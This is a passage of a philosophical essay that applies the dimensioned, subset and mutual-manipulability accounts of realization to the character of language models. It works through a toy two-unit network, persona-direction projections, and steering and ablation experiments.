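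Endicott's case for the middle term is fairly strong when applied to characters. People want to know whether two models have the same character even when the models differ in size and their components don't correspond. In such cases, researchers can compare a property of each whole network, such as its projection onto a persona direction. They would still have to explain how each network comes to have that property.

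### Components of a character

Gillett and Endicott don't discuss language models, but the dimensioned account can be applied to them. The character would be a property of the running network, and its realizers would be properties of components such as attention heads and perceptrons. An attention head can bring information from one token to another, and a perceptron can add a certain vector when it receives a certain pattern, but neither component can itself be kind.

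Here is an invented example of what the account would need to supply for a kind assistant:

- One attention head brings information from the instruction to be caring to the token that the network is now processing.
- A second head brings signs of distress from the user's message.
- A perceptron responds when both are present, and adds a vector that leads later layers to favour comforting words.
- Another perceptron responds to the caring instruction together with a request for mockery, and adds a vector that favours a refusal.

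Real networks may work quite differently, but an account of one would still need to identify its components, what each contributes, and how the contributions combine so that the network comforts and refuses in the right circumstances. A list of components that are active during kind replies would leave out the last two.

A character is probably more like the neuron than the pile of sand. Every layer adds its result to the residual stream, which makes a character resemble an aggregate, but each layer also responds to what earlier layers have added. Exchanging an early attention head with a late one would probably ruin the character.

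The projection at any one layer, however, is a simple sum. If c₀ is the vector that a token starts with, and c₁ to cₖ are the vectors that the layers have added so far, then

x = (c₀ · v) + (c₁ · v) + … + (cₖ · v)

This makes the projection rather like the polarity of a water molecule, which belongs to the whole and is the vector sum of what the parts contribute. In Endicott's scheme, the projection would be a candidate for the middle term, and the components that raise or lower it would be its realizers.

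Realization is supposed to be instantaneous, but a network's layers run one after another, so early components affect later ones causally. The ion channel's sub-units likewise have to move before any ions pass. Aizawa and Gillett treat such a sequence as an activity that the parts' activities implement, and reserve "realization" for properties. The realizers of kindness would then be the components' standing powers, meaning what each *would* add in response to each input.

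Unlike the projection, those powers persist between a user's messages. Since two conversations share the same weights, whatever makes one kinder than the other must then lie in the stored keys and values. On this reading, the current projection is a step in exercising the character, not a realizer of it.

If a character instead exists only while the network is running, the projection can help to realize it, but only together with other properties. Endicott discusses Shoemaker's objection that a realizer should be sufficient for what it realizes, whereas no property of a single atom is sufficient for any property of the diamond. Endicott answers that the atoms' properties are jointly sufficient. Likewise, if a persona direction counts as a component, which is open to dispute, its projection would be only one of the instances F1 to Fn, alongside the properties of whatever detects distress and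 whatever finds comforting words. The instances may also include projections onto other directions, since Lu and colleagues needed several dimensions to cover most of the variation among roles.

A perceptron that turns a high projection and a sad message into comforting words does part of the job itself. The temperature of the eye, by contrast, is a background condition, because it only allows the protein to keep the properties that let it do its job. So we can't treat everything except the projection as a background condition.

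Not every component of the network helps realize its character. Gillett imagines two aluminium corkscrews, one of which has a trace element that tints it yellow. The element contributes nothing to pulling corks, so both corkscrews realize that capacity in the same way. Likewise, a component that only makes an assistant use shorter sentences does not help realize its kindness, even if it raises the projection onto a direction that researchers have labelled "kind".

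### The two units

The toy network is small enough for most of a dimensioned account. Let a be the first unit's activation, 0.72, and b the second's, 0.96. The two sums that matter to the character are

x = 0.6a + 0.8b

x + y = −0.2a + 1.4b

The network comforts upset users if x is at least 1, and declines to mock people if x + y is at least 1. Setting each unit to zero in turn shows what the other contributes.

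| Active units | x | x + y | Comforts? | Declines to mock? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.2 | 1.2 | Yes | Yes |
| First only | 0.432 | −0.144 | No | No |
| Second only | 0.768 | 1.344 | No | Yes |

Neither unit's activation is enough for the comforting, but the two together are. The second unit's activation is enough for the refusals, and the first's works slightly against them. So the two dispositions that make up this small character have different realizers.

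The entries of the direction v, 0.6 and 0.8, are the rates at which the two units' activity counts towards comforting, so v is not a third contributor. Listing x beside the units would count their contributions twice. If directions can be parts, the network could instead be divided into x and y. With y at zero, x would supply all of both sums, but it would not be the only realizer, because something must also recognize an upset user, compare x with 1 and produce the comforting words. The network's rules stand in for the parts that do this, and a complete dimensioned account would have to include those parts too.

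A second network has the same rules, but its units have activations of 0 and 1.5, with x at 1.2 and y at 0.9. It also comforts upset users and declines to mock people, although its first unit contributes nothing. On the dimensioned account, this is a case of multiple realization.

It resembles Aizawa and Gillett's main example, human colour vision. Two men with normal colour vision can have red-sensitive proteins that differ in one amino acid and respond best to slightly different wavelengths. Both can read the numerals in the standard Ishihara test, but a more sensitive colour-matching test can distinguish them. *The multiple realization of human color vision revisited* treats them as sharing one property, normal colour vision, while differing in how finely they discriminate colours.

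The two toy networks also differ under a finer test. If y falls by 0.5, the first network's x + y drops to 0.7 and it starts to mock people, while the second, at 1.6, still declines. One could say that they share a character but differ in how robust it is, or that they have two different characters. Aizawa and Gillett argue that in such cases, whether to split a property depends partly on what the higher-level theory (here, a theory of character) requires, and not only on how the realizers differ.

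## The subset account: a character's causal powers among its realizer's

If a network's activations already bring about every comforting reply it writes, its kindness may seem to have nothing left to do. Philosophers of mind call this the exclusion problem. Bennett (2024), in *Emergence, Exclusion, and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy*, presents it as five claims that can't all be true:

- Mental properties are distinct from physical properties.
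- Mental events have physical effects.
- Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
- An event with two sufficient causes, neither of which causes the other, is a case of overdetermination, like the breaking of a window that two rocks hit at once.
- Mental causes do not routinely overdetermine their effects.

The subset account gives philosophers a reason to reject the fourth claim. Sydney Shoemaker, Jessica Wilson and Lenny Clapp have each defended a version of it. Baysan's *Causal Powers and the Necessity of Realization* formulates it as the claim that property P realizes property M if and only if M's causal powers are a non-empty proper subset of P's. "Non-empty" means that M has some causal powers, and "proper" means that P has at least one power M lacks, so they are different properties. Shoemaker also requires the same object to have both properties, which makes his account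 flat.

Towl's *The Subset View of Realization* uses pain as an example. The firing of C-fibres makes people groan and avoid whatever is hurting them, but it can also send a current into an electrode or make a cell take up a tracer. Pain has only the first two of these powers.

In the toy network, having x at 1.2 confers the powers to comfort upset users, to decline to mock people and to print "1.2" on the display. The character has only the first two:

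{comforting, declining to mock} ⊂ {comforting, declining to mock, printing "1.2"}

So having x at 1.2 would realize the character. Having x at 1.3 would realize it too, because the network would have the same two powers plus the power to print "1.3". This makes multiple realization easy to explain, since different sets of powers can share a subset. But this result assumes that y is at 0.

### Powers with conditions attached

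A steel knife can cut wood. Its shape alone doesn't give it this power, since a knife-shaped piece of butter can't cut wood, but the shape does contribute. Gibb explains in *The Entailment Problem and the Subset Account of Property Realization* how Shoemaker handles such cases. Being knife-shaped gives an object the *conditional power* to cut wood if it is made of steel, and another to leave a knife-shaped dent in wax if it is made of wood. An object that is both knife-shaped and made of steel has an unconditional power to cut wood. For Shoemaker, two conditional powers are identical only if they are powers to do the same thing under the same conditions.

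Given the toy network's rules, the powers are as follows.

| Property | Comforting | Declining to mock | Printing "1.2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| x at 1.2 | Outright | If y is at least −0.2 | If a display is attached |
| x at 1.2 and y at 0 | Outright | Outright | If a display is attached |
| The character | Outright | Outright | No |

Shoemaker counts declining outright and declining on a condition as different powers. The character has the power to decline outright, which having x at 1.2 does not confer by itself, so that property doesn't realize the character after all. The realizer is the combined property of having x at 1.2 and y at 0.

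### Types of power and instances of power

Jessica Wilson's version leads to a different result because it concerns particular occasions. Two networks that can comfort people have the same *type* of power, but each has its own instance, or *token*, of it. In *Non-Reductive Realization and the Powers-Based Subset Strategy* (2011), Wilson requires the token powers of the realized state on a given occasion to be a proper subset of those of the state that realizes it then. By a power, she means only the contribution that having a feature makes, or could make, to an effect in certain circumstances, as she explains in her 2024 replies in *Author Meets Critics Session on Metaphysical Emergence*.

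The refusals depend on the sum x + y, which equals x here since y is 0. If the value of y counts as part of the circumstances, having x at 1.2 contributes to both comforting and declining on this occasion, so it meets the token condition.

Brian McLaughlin's 2009 review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises an objection to Shoemaker that also favours comparing tokens. Shoemaker discusses someone who takes an umbrella because they believe that it is raining, want to keep dry and think umbrellas keep off rain. Suppose that brain state P1 realizes the belief about rain and leads to this action by combining with P2, P3 and P4, which realize the other attitudes. Another creature could have the same beliefs and desires but quite different realizers, which can't combine with P2, P3 and P4. But the belief has the power to produce the action in combination with P2, P3 and P4. By Shoemaker's definition,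 whatever realizes the belief must also have that power, so nothing in the second creature can realize it.

Language models would raise the same problem. A projection in a Llama model has its effects by combining with Llama's later layers, and it can't combine with those of another company's model. If the powers of kindness included the power to combine with Llama's layers, no other model could be kind. Comparing token powers seems to avoid this, because each model's kindness then needs only the powers it has in that model.

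### Red, scarlet and real causal work

Shoemaker compares realization to the relation between red and scarlet. Red is a determinable, a general property that things can have in more specific ways, called determinates, such as scarlet. Schroer, in *Can determinable properties earn their keep?*, reports Shoemaker's view that mental properties are determinables, and that a determinable's powers are a proper subset of the powers of each of its determinates. Being scarlet, for example, gives a flag all the powers that being red does, and some others.

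In the toy network, *having x between 1 and 5* is a determinable of *having x at 1.2*. The determinable confers the power to comfort, but not the power to print "1.2", which requires that exact value.

The subset account is supposed to show how a realized property can be a cause without competing with its realizer. Pineda and Vicente, in *Shoemaker's analysis of realization*, describe Shoemaker's example of a firing squad whose salvo kills a man named Smith, though only Jones's shot hits him. The salvo killed Smith and so did Jones's shot, but nobody would say that his death had two independent causes. Jessica Wilson adds that a realized property can matter in its own right without having any new powers. Someone who reaches for a drink because of thirst would still have done so if a different brain state had realized the thirst. Likewise, the toy network would still have comforted the user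 if x had been 1.3.

Critics reply that the determinate property does all the causing. Nobody can paint a wall red without painting it some particular shade, and painting it that shade is enough to make it red. In *Do Determinables Exist? (2)*, a blogger sympathetic to Shoemaker discusses an argument by Carl Gillett and Brad Rives that only determinate properties exist. Towl thinks such reasoning proves too much. We could define a single property by *all* of an object's causal powers at a given moment. The object's mass would add nothing to that property, but physicists don't conclude that mass doesn't exist.

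That seems a good reply, but it leaves open which subsets of powers correspond to real properties. The powers to comfort people and to print "1.2" also form a subset of the toy network's powers, and nobody would call that pair a character. Towl suggests looking for clusters of powers that support predictions about new cases. Loi's proposal that people could recognize Claude in unseen replies, without branding or catchphrases, would be a test of this kind. If users who had seen a model comfort people could predict how it would respond to requests for mockery, we would have some reason to group the two dispositions.

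Another answer comes from Bellazzi's work on vitamin B12, which Jessica Wilson discusses. Any of four molecular forms can realize the vitamin's functions, and a single form can have several functions. Bellazzi thinks evolution helps determine which sets of chemical powers count as a function. Training could perhaps do the same for characters by rewarding some dispositions together. The example also suggests that a single projection might realize two traits, such as kindness and wordiness, each with a different subset of the projection's powers.

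### Bennett on shared powers

Bennett accepts that an intimate relation between two causes can prevent overdetermination, but doubts that shared powers are the best explanation. For that explanation to work, the realized property's powers must be numerically the *same* as some of the realizer's, much as two people who throw a rock together throw only one rock. Having fewer powers is not enough, because a rock has fewer powers than an iPhone, yet someone who throws both at a window can still overdetermine its breaking. Having exactly similar powers is not enough either, because two people can throw indistinguishable rocks at the same spot. Bennett thinks that requiring numerical sameness commits the subset theorist to powers that one can count like pebbles in a bucket, which is a larger commitment than it first appears.

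Jessica Wilson replies that the pebbles are only a convenient picture. On her view, the realized feature and its realizer are two causes whose contributions to the effect overlap. She argues that even a philosopher who thinks causation is just regularity can make sense of this. The toy network gives her some support. A single rule leads from x to the comforting reply, and it is natural to treat the network's power to comfort as one power whether we attribute it to the character or to x, which we can do without thinking of powers as little objects.

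Bennett's own explanation uses counterfactuals. Two causes overdetermine an effect only if each would still have produced it without the other, and both of these claims must be more than trivially true. When a realizer guarantees what it realizes, at least one of them is false or only trivially true. If x is at 1.2, y is at 0 and the rules are fixed, the toy network must have its character. The realizer therefore can't act without the character, so the case doesn't meet Bennett's condition for overdetermination.

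Jessica Wilson offers a counterexample to Bennett's condition in which Billy and Suzy agree that each will throw a ball at the window only if the other does. If either hadn't thrown, neither would have, yet the two throws overdetermine the breaking. The example seems to miss the point, because the condition concerns what would happen if one threw and the other broke the agreement by not throwing, and in that case the window would still break. Wilson's complaint that counterfactual judgments vary with context is more persuasive.

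Bennett also objects that the subset account does not show that mental properties cause anything. It defines them as having some of their realizers' powers, and anyone who doubts that they have powers will deny that they fit the definition. Jessica Wilson agrees that showing they have powers takes separate arguments for each kind of case. A character is an easier case than a mind, because a network with the right dispositions can plainly do something. But this causal role is limited, since saying that a network comforted someone because it is disposed to comfort people doesn't explain very much.

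### Does the realizer guarantee the character?

A realizer is supposed to be sufficient for what it realizes. Shoemaker's 2007 version of the account failed this requirement. It defined a property by both what it can cause (its forward-looking features) and what can cause it (its backward-looking features). A general property can come about in more ways than any one of its realizers can, so it has more backward-looking features than any one realizer does. McLaughlin objected that having the realizer's smaller set doesn't guarantee having the general property's larger set. Pineda and Vicente report that Shoemaker then went back to defining properties by their forward-looking powers alone.

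Even then, sufficiency takes some work to establish. Baysan breaks it down into steps:

1. Having P guarantees having P's powers.
2. Having P's powers guarantees having M's, which are among them.
3. Having M's powers guarantees having M.

The second step is a matter of logic, but the first and third need assumptions about how properties relate to powers, and many philosophers reject them. For a character the third step is safe, because having the dispositions is all there is to having the character. (If being Claude also required having been trained by Anthropic, a perfect imitation would have the powers without being Claude.)

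The first step is a problem for a projection because having x at 1.2 leads to comforting only under the right rules. Shoemaker faces a similar problem if the laws of nature could have given a property different powers, and he solves it by including the actual laws in the realizer. A network's weights are not laws of nature, but one could include them in the same way, so that the realizer would be having x at 1.2 in a network with these rules.

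### Conjunctive properties

The conjunctive property of being kind and fluent in French seems to have all the powers of kindness and some others, so by the simple definition it realizes kindness. But being kind doesn't consist in being kind and fluent in French. Shoemaker's 2001 definition therefore rules out realizers that have the realized property as a conjunct. He later allowed some exceptions, since he thought scarlet might turn out to be red combined with a further property that narrows how red's powers operate.

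McLaughlin and Gibb both argue that conjunctions don't always have the powers of their conjuncts. Being struck gives a match the power to light if it is dry, but being struck *and wet* doesn't, because nothing can be wet and dry at once. Similarly, in the toy network, having x at 1.2 confers the power to decline to mock people if y is at least −0.2, but having x at 1.2 *and y at −0.5* does not.

Shoemaker replied to Gibb that a knife-shaped piece of butter would cut wood if, impossibly, it were also made of steel. But on the standard theory of such conditionals, anything follows from an impossible supposition. The butter would then also have the power to turn wood invisible if it were made of steel, along with endlessly many other such powers.

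Gibb uses this result to construct a case in which the subset account gets realization backwards. An electric circuit has three switches, A, B and C. With A in position 1, the yellow bulb shines if C is in position 5, and the green bulb shines if B is in position 3 and C is in position 5. The conjunctive property of having A in position 1 and B in position 4 still lets the yellow bulb shine if C is in position 5, but it can't help to light the green one. Counting only these powers, the property of having A in position 1 has all the conjunction's powers, plus the power to help light the green bulb. The subset account therefore implies that having A in position 1 realizes the conjunction, even though A can be in position 1 without B being in position 4.

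One could object that the conjunction has other powers, for example if someone added a wire that let switch B light another bulb. Gibb answers by adding further properties that block each such change, such as a strip of wood where the wire would go. A subset theorist could also forbid a conjunct from realizing its own conjunction, but Gibb calls this ad hoc without an independent reason.

This is a serious problem for a general theory of realization, but probably a less serious one for the account of character. The circuit case works because having B in position 4 depends on where a switch is, and having the right powers doesn't guarantee that the switch is there. A character has no component like this, so a network that has both dispositions has the character.

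### Audi and Gillett

Paul Audi's objections concern what makes a property the property it is. If a property is just a collection of powers, as Shoemaker long held, then a realizer consists of the realized property's powers plus some others, and the realized property is part of its realizer. But wholes usually depend on their parts. Pineda and Vicente describe how Audi and Kevin Morris use the firing squad example against Shoemaker. The salvo killed Smith because Jones's shot did, so if the analogy holds, the brain state has its effects because of the mental state. In a network, x would depend on the character, when the character is supposed to depend on x.

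Audi thinks a new exclusion problem arises if properties instead *confer* powers on whatever has them. If x at 1.2 already gives the network its power to comfort people, the character does not need to confer it again.

Towl answers the first objection by denying that realized properties are parts of their realizers. Catching fly balls is part of an outfielder's role in baseball, but it doesn't follow that the role is built out of smaller roles that could exist first. Jessica Wilson's definition, quoted in Paolini Paoletti's *Not So Weak Emergence* (2024), allows a simpler answer. It requires that the realized feature depend materially on its base at the time and that it have a non-empty proper subset of the base's token powers. Because dependence is a separate condition, its direction doesn't have to come from the subset relation. In the toy network it comes from the rules, which make the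 dispositions depend on x and y. And if a power is only a contribution to an effect, it is less clear that x and the character compete to confer it.

In *Moving beyond the subset model of Realization*, Gillett (2010) uses his point that parts and wholes have different kinds of powers to object to the subset account. He argues that the account misdescribes how scientists explain wholes by their parts. If he is right, the powers of kindness can't be among those of an attention head.

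*An argument for power inheritance* (Baysan 2016) defends the claim that a realized property's powers are among its realizer's. Suppose that anything with C-fibre stimulation must be in pain, and that anything in pain has the power to cry. Then anything with C-fibre stimulation has the power to cry. For Baysan, a property has a power if the laws of nature ensure that everything with the property has that power, so the power to cry is among the powers of C-fibre stimulation. The argument works for any realizer that guarantees the realized property and belongs to the same individual. Gillett rejects the assumption that they belong to the same individual, because he thinks realizers usually belong to a thing's parts. Attention heads are parts of a network, so the subset account is a poor guide to what they do, but it could still apply to properties of the whole network.

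### Which property has the character's powers?

The best candidate among those properties is having a projection of at least 1 at some layer. This property has powers that the character lacks, such as making a researcher's probe give a high reading. It is less clear whether it also has all of the character's powers.

The power that a projection at layer 20 confers is conditional on what the later layers are like. On Shoemaker's standard, the powers that kindness confers must be conditional on the same things. Kindness does have conditions, since even a kind assistant can't comfort someone whose language it doesn't understand. But being kind doesn't require later layers that respond to one particular direction, because another model might be kind without using that direction.

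The other option is to include the conditions in the realizer. Baysan does this for pain. No one is in pain when C-fibres fire in a Petri dish, so the realizer of pain has to include some of the fibres' surroundings. The corresponding property of a language model would be having a projection of at least 1 together with suitable weights, stored keys and values, and projections onto other directions. If those are specified fully enough, this property confers all the character's powers without further conditions.

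But the condition is now too easy to meet. The complete state of the network, including every weight, confers all of the character's powers and many more, so it also realizes the character. So does any smaller state that still confers all of those powers. The subset relation doesn't distinguish a state that contains only what is required for kindness from one that also contains all the model's information about chemistry.

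Comparing token powers allows the projection to remain the candidate realizer, because the weights can count as circumstances. It also usefully requires the projection to contribute to *every* disposition in the character. A feature that detects sadness may contribute to comforting people but make no difference to whether the network mocks them. It would then fail to realize the character, however much it contributed to comforting. Steering experiments could help show whether a persona projection contributes to all of the character's dispositions.

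The model's ability to write English would pass the subset test, though. It contributes to the comforting words and the refusals, but also to recipes and legal summaries, so it has many powers that the character lacks. The character also depends on it, at least in English conversations. But most people would say that this ability only lets a kind assistant express its kindness, since a cruel one needs it just as much. To prefer the projection, a subset theorist would have to add that a realizer must make the difference between having the character and lacking it, and that requirement doesn't follow from comparing sets of powers.

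## The mutual manipulability account: constitution tested by intervention

Carl Craver, who co-wrote *Realization*, has built a philosophical account of constitutive relevance around experiments that can show which parts of a system make a difference to what it does. Constitutive relevance is the relation between a working component and the behaviour it helps to make up. For example, a car's running engine is constitutively relevant to its cruising along the road. By contrast, the driver's decision to set off is a cause of the cruising, and the noise of the car is an effect.

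*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that many interpretability researchers are looking for mechanisms in the philosophers' sense, meaning parts and activities organized to produce a phenomenon. These researchers already infer what a component does by ablating it, steering it or patching it (replacing its activation with one from another run) and observing the model's behaviour. Craver adds the reverse experiment, which changes the behaviour of the whole and measures the part.

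### Woodward's interventions

Craver relies on James Woodward's theory of causation. On this theory, X causes Y if someone could change Y by intervening on X while holding other relevant variables fixed. An intervention on X must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. When air pressure falls, for example, a barometer's needle drops and a storm often follows. The fall in pressure is not an intervention on the needle, because it affects the weather by a separate route. Pushing the needle by hand is an intervention, and it has no effect on the weather, so the needle doesn't cause the storm.

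Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016), quote Woodward's conditions for a variable I that intervenes on X with respect to Y:

- I causes X.
- I acts as a switch, so that X no longer depends on its other causes.
- Every causal route from I to Y goes through X.
- I is statistically independent of anything that causes Y by a route that bypasses X.

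Philosophers call an intervention that meets all four conditions ideal, or surgical. It only has to be possible, and it needn't involve a person. Peter Menzies and Huw Price based an earlier theory on free action, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives reasons to think this basis is inadequate, since a free action can affect X and Y by separate routes.

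In a language model, ablation meets the switch condition, because it sets the projection to zero whatever the prompt. Ordinary steering does not, because it adds a fixed amount to a projection that still depends on the prompt. A researcher who wants a switch can instead set the projection to a chosen value c:

h′ = h + (c − h · v)v

Ablation is the case in which c is 0.

### Experiments in both directions

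In 2007, Craver proposed that the activity of a part is constitutively relevant to the behaviour of a whole if:

- the part belongs to the whole,
- some ideal intervention on the part's activity would change the whole's behaviour, and
- some ideal intervention on the whole's behaviour would change the part's activity.

*Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) illustrates the idea with a roundworm that backs away when something touches its head. To test whether a sensory neuron is a component of this behaviour, biologists can run bottom-up experiments, in which they inhibit the neuron and see whether the worm still reverses when touched, or stimulate it and see whether the worm reverses without a touch. In a top-down experiment, they tap the worm's head and record from the neuron as the worm reverses.

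The two directions of intervention exclude different things. Blood flow in the brain increases when someone performs a mental task, but preventing the increase would not stop the person from performing it. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) points out that Craver therefore concludes that the blood flow is not a component of the task. A person whose heart has stopped cannot complete a half-written word, but completing words has little effect on the heartbeat, so Craver treats the heart as a background condition.

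Craver and colleagues now hold that a part is irrelevant only if it fails in both directions, and that failing in one leaves the question open. This is hard to reconcile with Craver's dismissal of the blood flow, which failed in only one direction.

### A caring prompt in the toy network

For a character, steering is the bottom-up experiment. The natural top-down experiment is to prompt a model into the character and measure the projection.

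Suppose that, without instructions, the toy network's activations are 0.6 and −0.2. Then x is 0.2 and y is −0.6, and the network doesn't comfort upset users and agrees to mock people. A prompt that tells it to be caring changes the activations to the earlier values of 0.72 and 0.96, which raises x to 1.2 and y to 0.

| Condition | x | y | x + y | Comforts? | Declines to mock? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
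| No prompt | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.4 | No | No |
| Caring prompt | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Caring prompt, v ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| No prompt, steering by 1 | 1.2 | −0.6 | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| No prompt, steering by 1.4 | 1.6 | −0.6 | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |

The results suggest that x passes both the top-down and bottom-up tests. When the prompt gives the network its character, x rises, and when a researcher changes x, the network's behaviour changes. The display passes only the top-down test. Its reading changes from "0.2" to "1.2" when the prompt gives the network its character, but altering the display does not change how the network treats people.

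With a real persona direction, the top-down experiment can succeed for an uninteresting reason. If researchers measure the projection under the same contrasting prompts that they used to extract the direction, on the same responses, the difference between the two averages is

d · v = ‖d‖

which is positive for any two sets of prompts whose average activations differ at all. The experiment is informative only if the researchers bring about the character in a new way, such as with differently worded instructions or a long conversation that draws it out.

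### Fat-handed interventions

Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that no top-down experiment can be an ideal intervention. Their example is the Mimosa, a plant whose leaves move when someone touches them. Certain cells release potassium ions, lose pressure and collapse, and these events make up the movement. Mutual manipulability requires an ideal intervention on the movement with respect to, say, the potassium release. The argument against this goes as follows:

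1. The movement can't change unless something in the cells changes.
2. So anything that causes a change in the movement also causes a change in the cells.
3. The movement doesn't cause that change, because what happens in the cells is part of the movement, and wholes don't cause their own parts.
4. So the cause affects the cells by a route that bypasses the movement, which breaks Woodward's third condition.

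Touching the plant is therefore a *fat-handed* intervention, meaning that it has effects along more than one causal path, as when a thick finger presses two piano keys at once.

The caring prompt is also fat-handed. The toy network can't acquire its character without a change in x or y. The prompt changes the activations, which determine the character under the network's rules. So the prompt does manipulate the character, but only by causing the activations, and it can't show that the character has any downward influence on x.

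The prompt is also fat-handed in a more ordinary way, because it changes y as well as x. Craver and colleagues distinguish these two problems. Since x and y can vary independently, another prompt might change only one of them, or a researcher could hold y fixed. But with the rules fixed, no prompt could change the character without also changing x or y.

Accepting that parts and wholes cause each other would be one way to rescue the original test. Baumgartner and Gebharter think such causation would be very unlike the ordinary kind, because it would be full of loops and influence would pass instantly between overlapping things.

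### Constitution as a coupling that nobody can break

Woodward later relaxed the definition of an intervention, allowing an intervention on X to affect Y through whatever X supervenes on. Touching the plant then counts as an intervention on its movement, but the theory also implies that the movement causes the potassium release. Baumgartner and Gebharter avoid this result by requiring that some intervention change a cause strictly before its effect changes. The movement and the events in the cells overlap in time, so neither causes the other.

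The test is now consistent, but it provides little evidence. If every touch affects both the movement and the cells, the touch alone explains why they change together, without supposing that one constitutes the other. Likewise, a caring prompt could raise a projection and make a model kinder by separate routes, and the two would rise together even if the projection had no effect on the model's behavior.

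Baumgartner and Gebharter therefore look for further evidence. If the movement and the cells' activity were separate effects of the touch, researchers who kept trying new causes should eventually find one that changes the movement without affecting the cells. If they never do, the best explanation is that the cells' activity constitutes the movement. Romero's 2015 paper *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* also uses fat-handed interventions to explain how levels are related without causation between them.

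Baumgartner and Casini, in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution* (2017), turn this into a definition, which they call the No De-Coupling theory. Something is constitutively relevant to a phenomenon if and only if it belongs to a set of the phenomenon's parts such that:

- every cause of the phenomenon also affects at least one member of the set,
- the set has no redundant members, so the first condition would fail if one removed any of them, and
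- this coupling survives however many further causes researchers take into account.

Their example is a cruising car. An accident can stop the car and warp its ashtray, and starting the engine can turn on the air conditioning. But both causes also affect the engine, so the ashtray and the air conditioning are redundant. Since the definition covers every possible cause, no single experiment can establish constitution. The evidence has to be a long series of failed attempts to break the coupling.

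For a character, researchers would have to look for prompts, conversations or further training that change how a model treats people without changing its projection. In the toy network, anything that lowers y to −0.5 and leaves x at 1.2 would do this, because the network then starts to mock people. So the character is coupled to x and y together, because under fixed rules neither disposition can change unless x or y does, and neither variable is redundant. A real persona direction might similarly not be coupled to a character on its own but still be constitutively relevant as a member of a larger set.

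However, the definition seems too generous to reliable by-products. Suppose the display were built into the network. Anything that changed x would also change the display, so the display and y would be coupled to the character just as x and y are, and neither would be redundant. Baumgartner and Casini explain that causes reach the air conditioning only through the engine, but the redundancy condition doesn't reveal this in a set that omits the engine. The obvious way to exclude the display is to alter it and see that the character stays the same, but this is the old bottom-up experiment, which is not part of the definition.

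### Components between an input and an output

Craver and colleagues give up the idea that anyone intervenes on a whole with respect to its parts. They redescribe a phenomenon as a process that leads from an input to an output, such as from a tap on the worm's head to its backward movement. The tap is then an ordinary cause at the start of the process. In this they follow Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, and Prychitko (2019), in *The Causal Situationist Account of Constitutive Relevance*. Constitutive relevance is now *causal betweenness*: the input affects the component, and the component affects the output. For the worm's neuron, four findings would together be sufficient evidence:

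- Inhibiting the neuron while tapping the head prevents or alters the reversal.
- Stimulating the neuron produces the reversal.
- Tapping the head produces the reversal and activity in the neuron.
- The activity in the bottom-up experiments is of the same kind as in the top-down one, and within an overlapping range.

Craver and colleagues call the last requirement *matching*, and give an example of why it is needed. Brushing the worm's head with a hair makes the neuron fire faster, and overstimulating the neuron can kill it. But brushing the head cannot kill the neuron, so the neuron's firing is not a link between brushing and cell death.

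Steering experiments need matching too. Steering the toy network by 1 gives it the same x as the caring prompt does, and it comforts people but still mocks them. Steering by 1.4 stops the mockery, but only by raising x to 1.6, more than the prompt produces. So the matched experiments show that x is a component of the comforting but don't show that it is a component of the refusals to mock, even though x contributes to both. In real models, researchers would have to report the ranges of projections that prompts and steering each produce.

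Baumgartner and Casini (2025) object that Craver originally wanted constitution to be different from causation, but if components are links in a causal chain, explaining something by its components is a kind of causal explanation. They also object that the new test can't show that something is irrelevant, since passing it is sufficient for relevance but not necessary.

They also describe a network that passes all four tests even though no influence travels from the input through the supposed component to the output. The input affects the component in one background context, and the component affects the output only in others. A persona projection could behave like this. A caring prompt might raise it in conversations about homework, where the replies depend on something else, while steering it might change the replies only in conversations about grief.

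The remedy is to run the whole test in one kind of conversation and block the other routes. In the toy network, a researcher can give the caring prompt but hold y at −0.6, its value without the prompt. The network then comforts people, so the prompt's influence on comforting must pass through x. It still mocks them, so refusing to mock them also requires the route through y. If the researcher holds x at 0.2 and lets y rise to 0, the network neither comforts people nor refuses to mock them.

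### Acquiring a character and exercising it

Craver and colleagues point out that a mechanism is always a mechanism *for* some activity. A worm's reversing has a mechanism, and so do other things it does, but the worm itself does not. A character is a standing set of dispositions, so an experimenter has to decide which activity to study.

If the input is a caring instruction and the output is a comforting reply, the model takes on a character during the experiment and then acts on it. The instruction changes x, so the top-down experiment detects it. If the input is instead an upset message, the model already has the character and only exercises it. In the toy network, x stays at 1.2 when the message arrives, so the top-down experiment detects nothing.

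The upset message corresponds better to the tap on the worm's head. Instructing a model to be caring is more like rearing a worm that retreats from touch, and an experiment that uses such an instruction mostly shows how the model came to have the disposition.

Craver and colleagues discuss a component that top-down experiments would miss for this reason. A bicycle's bottom bracket holds the spindle that connects the pedals. The bicycle won't move without it, but pedalling doesn't change it. They count the bracket as a component but accept that their test can't detect it. Baumgartner and Casini reply that if pedalling has no effect on the bracket, the bracket can't be causally between the pedalling and the motion. If every standing condition counted as a component, gravity and mild weather would be components of cycling. Counting only parts of the bicycle would exclude these, but the revised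 account no longer requires parthood.

For characters, there is a good case for counting standing conditions as components, because a lasting disposition presumably depends on something that stays in place while the model exercises it. But then only bottom-up experiments could provide evidence that x is such a component. Real projections vary from token to token, so researchers could also check whether an upset message changes the projection before the model starts to reply.

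### Components, causes, effects and by-products

Steering and prompting together do distinguish a component from a by-product like the display, which changes with the prompt but doesn't affect the replies. They also distinguish a component from the prompt, because steering can change the character while the prompt stays the same.

Effects are harder to exclude, because a language model reads its own earlier replies. An unkind first reply is an effect of the character, but editing it to be kind might make the next reply kinder. So the first reply could pass both tests if the researcher treats the whole conversation as the output. Craver and colleagues allow for such feedback, as long as one describes the steps in order. Here, that means testing what leads to the first reply separately from what leads to the second.

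The experiments are least useful for telling whether a projection is part of what realizes a character or an earlier cause of it. Suppose a projection at layer 5 helps to produce the one at layer 20, and only the second belongs to the character's realizer. The caring prompt changes both, and steering either one changes the reply. Both lie causally between the prompt and the reply, so both are components on the revised account. If constitution is distinct from causation, the account includes too much, but the experiments provide no reason to favour one layer over the other.

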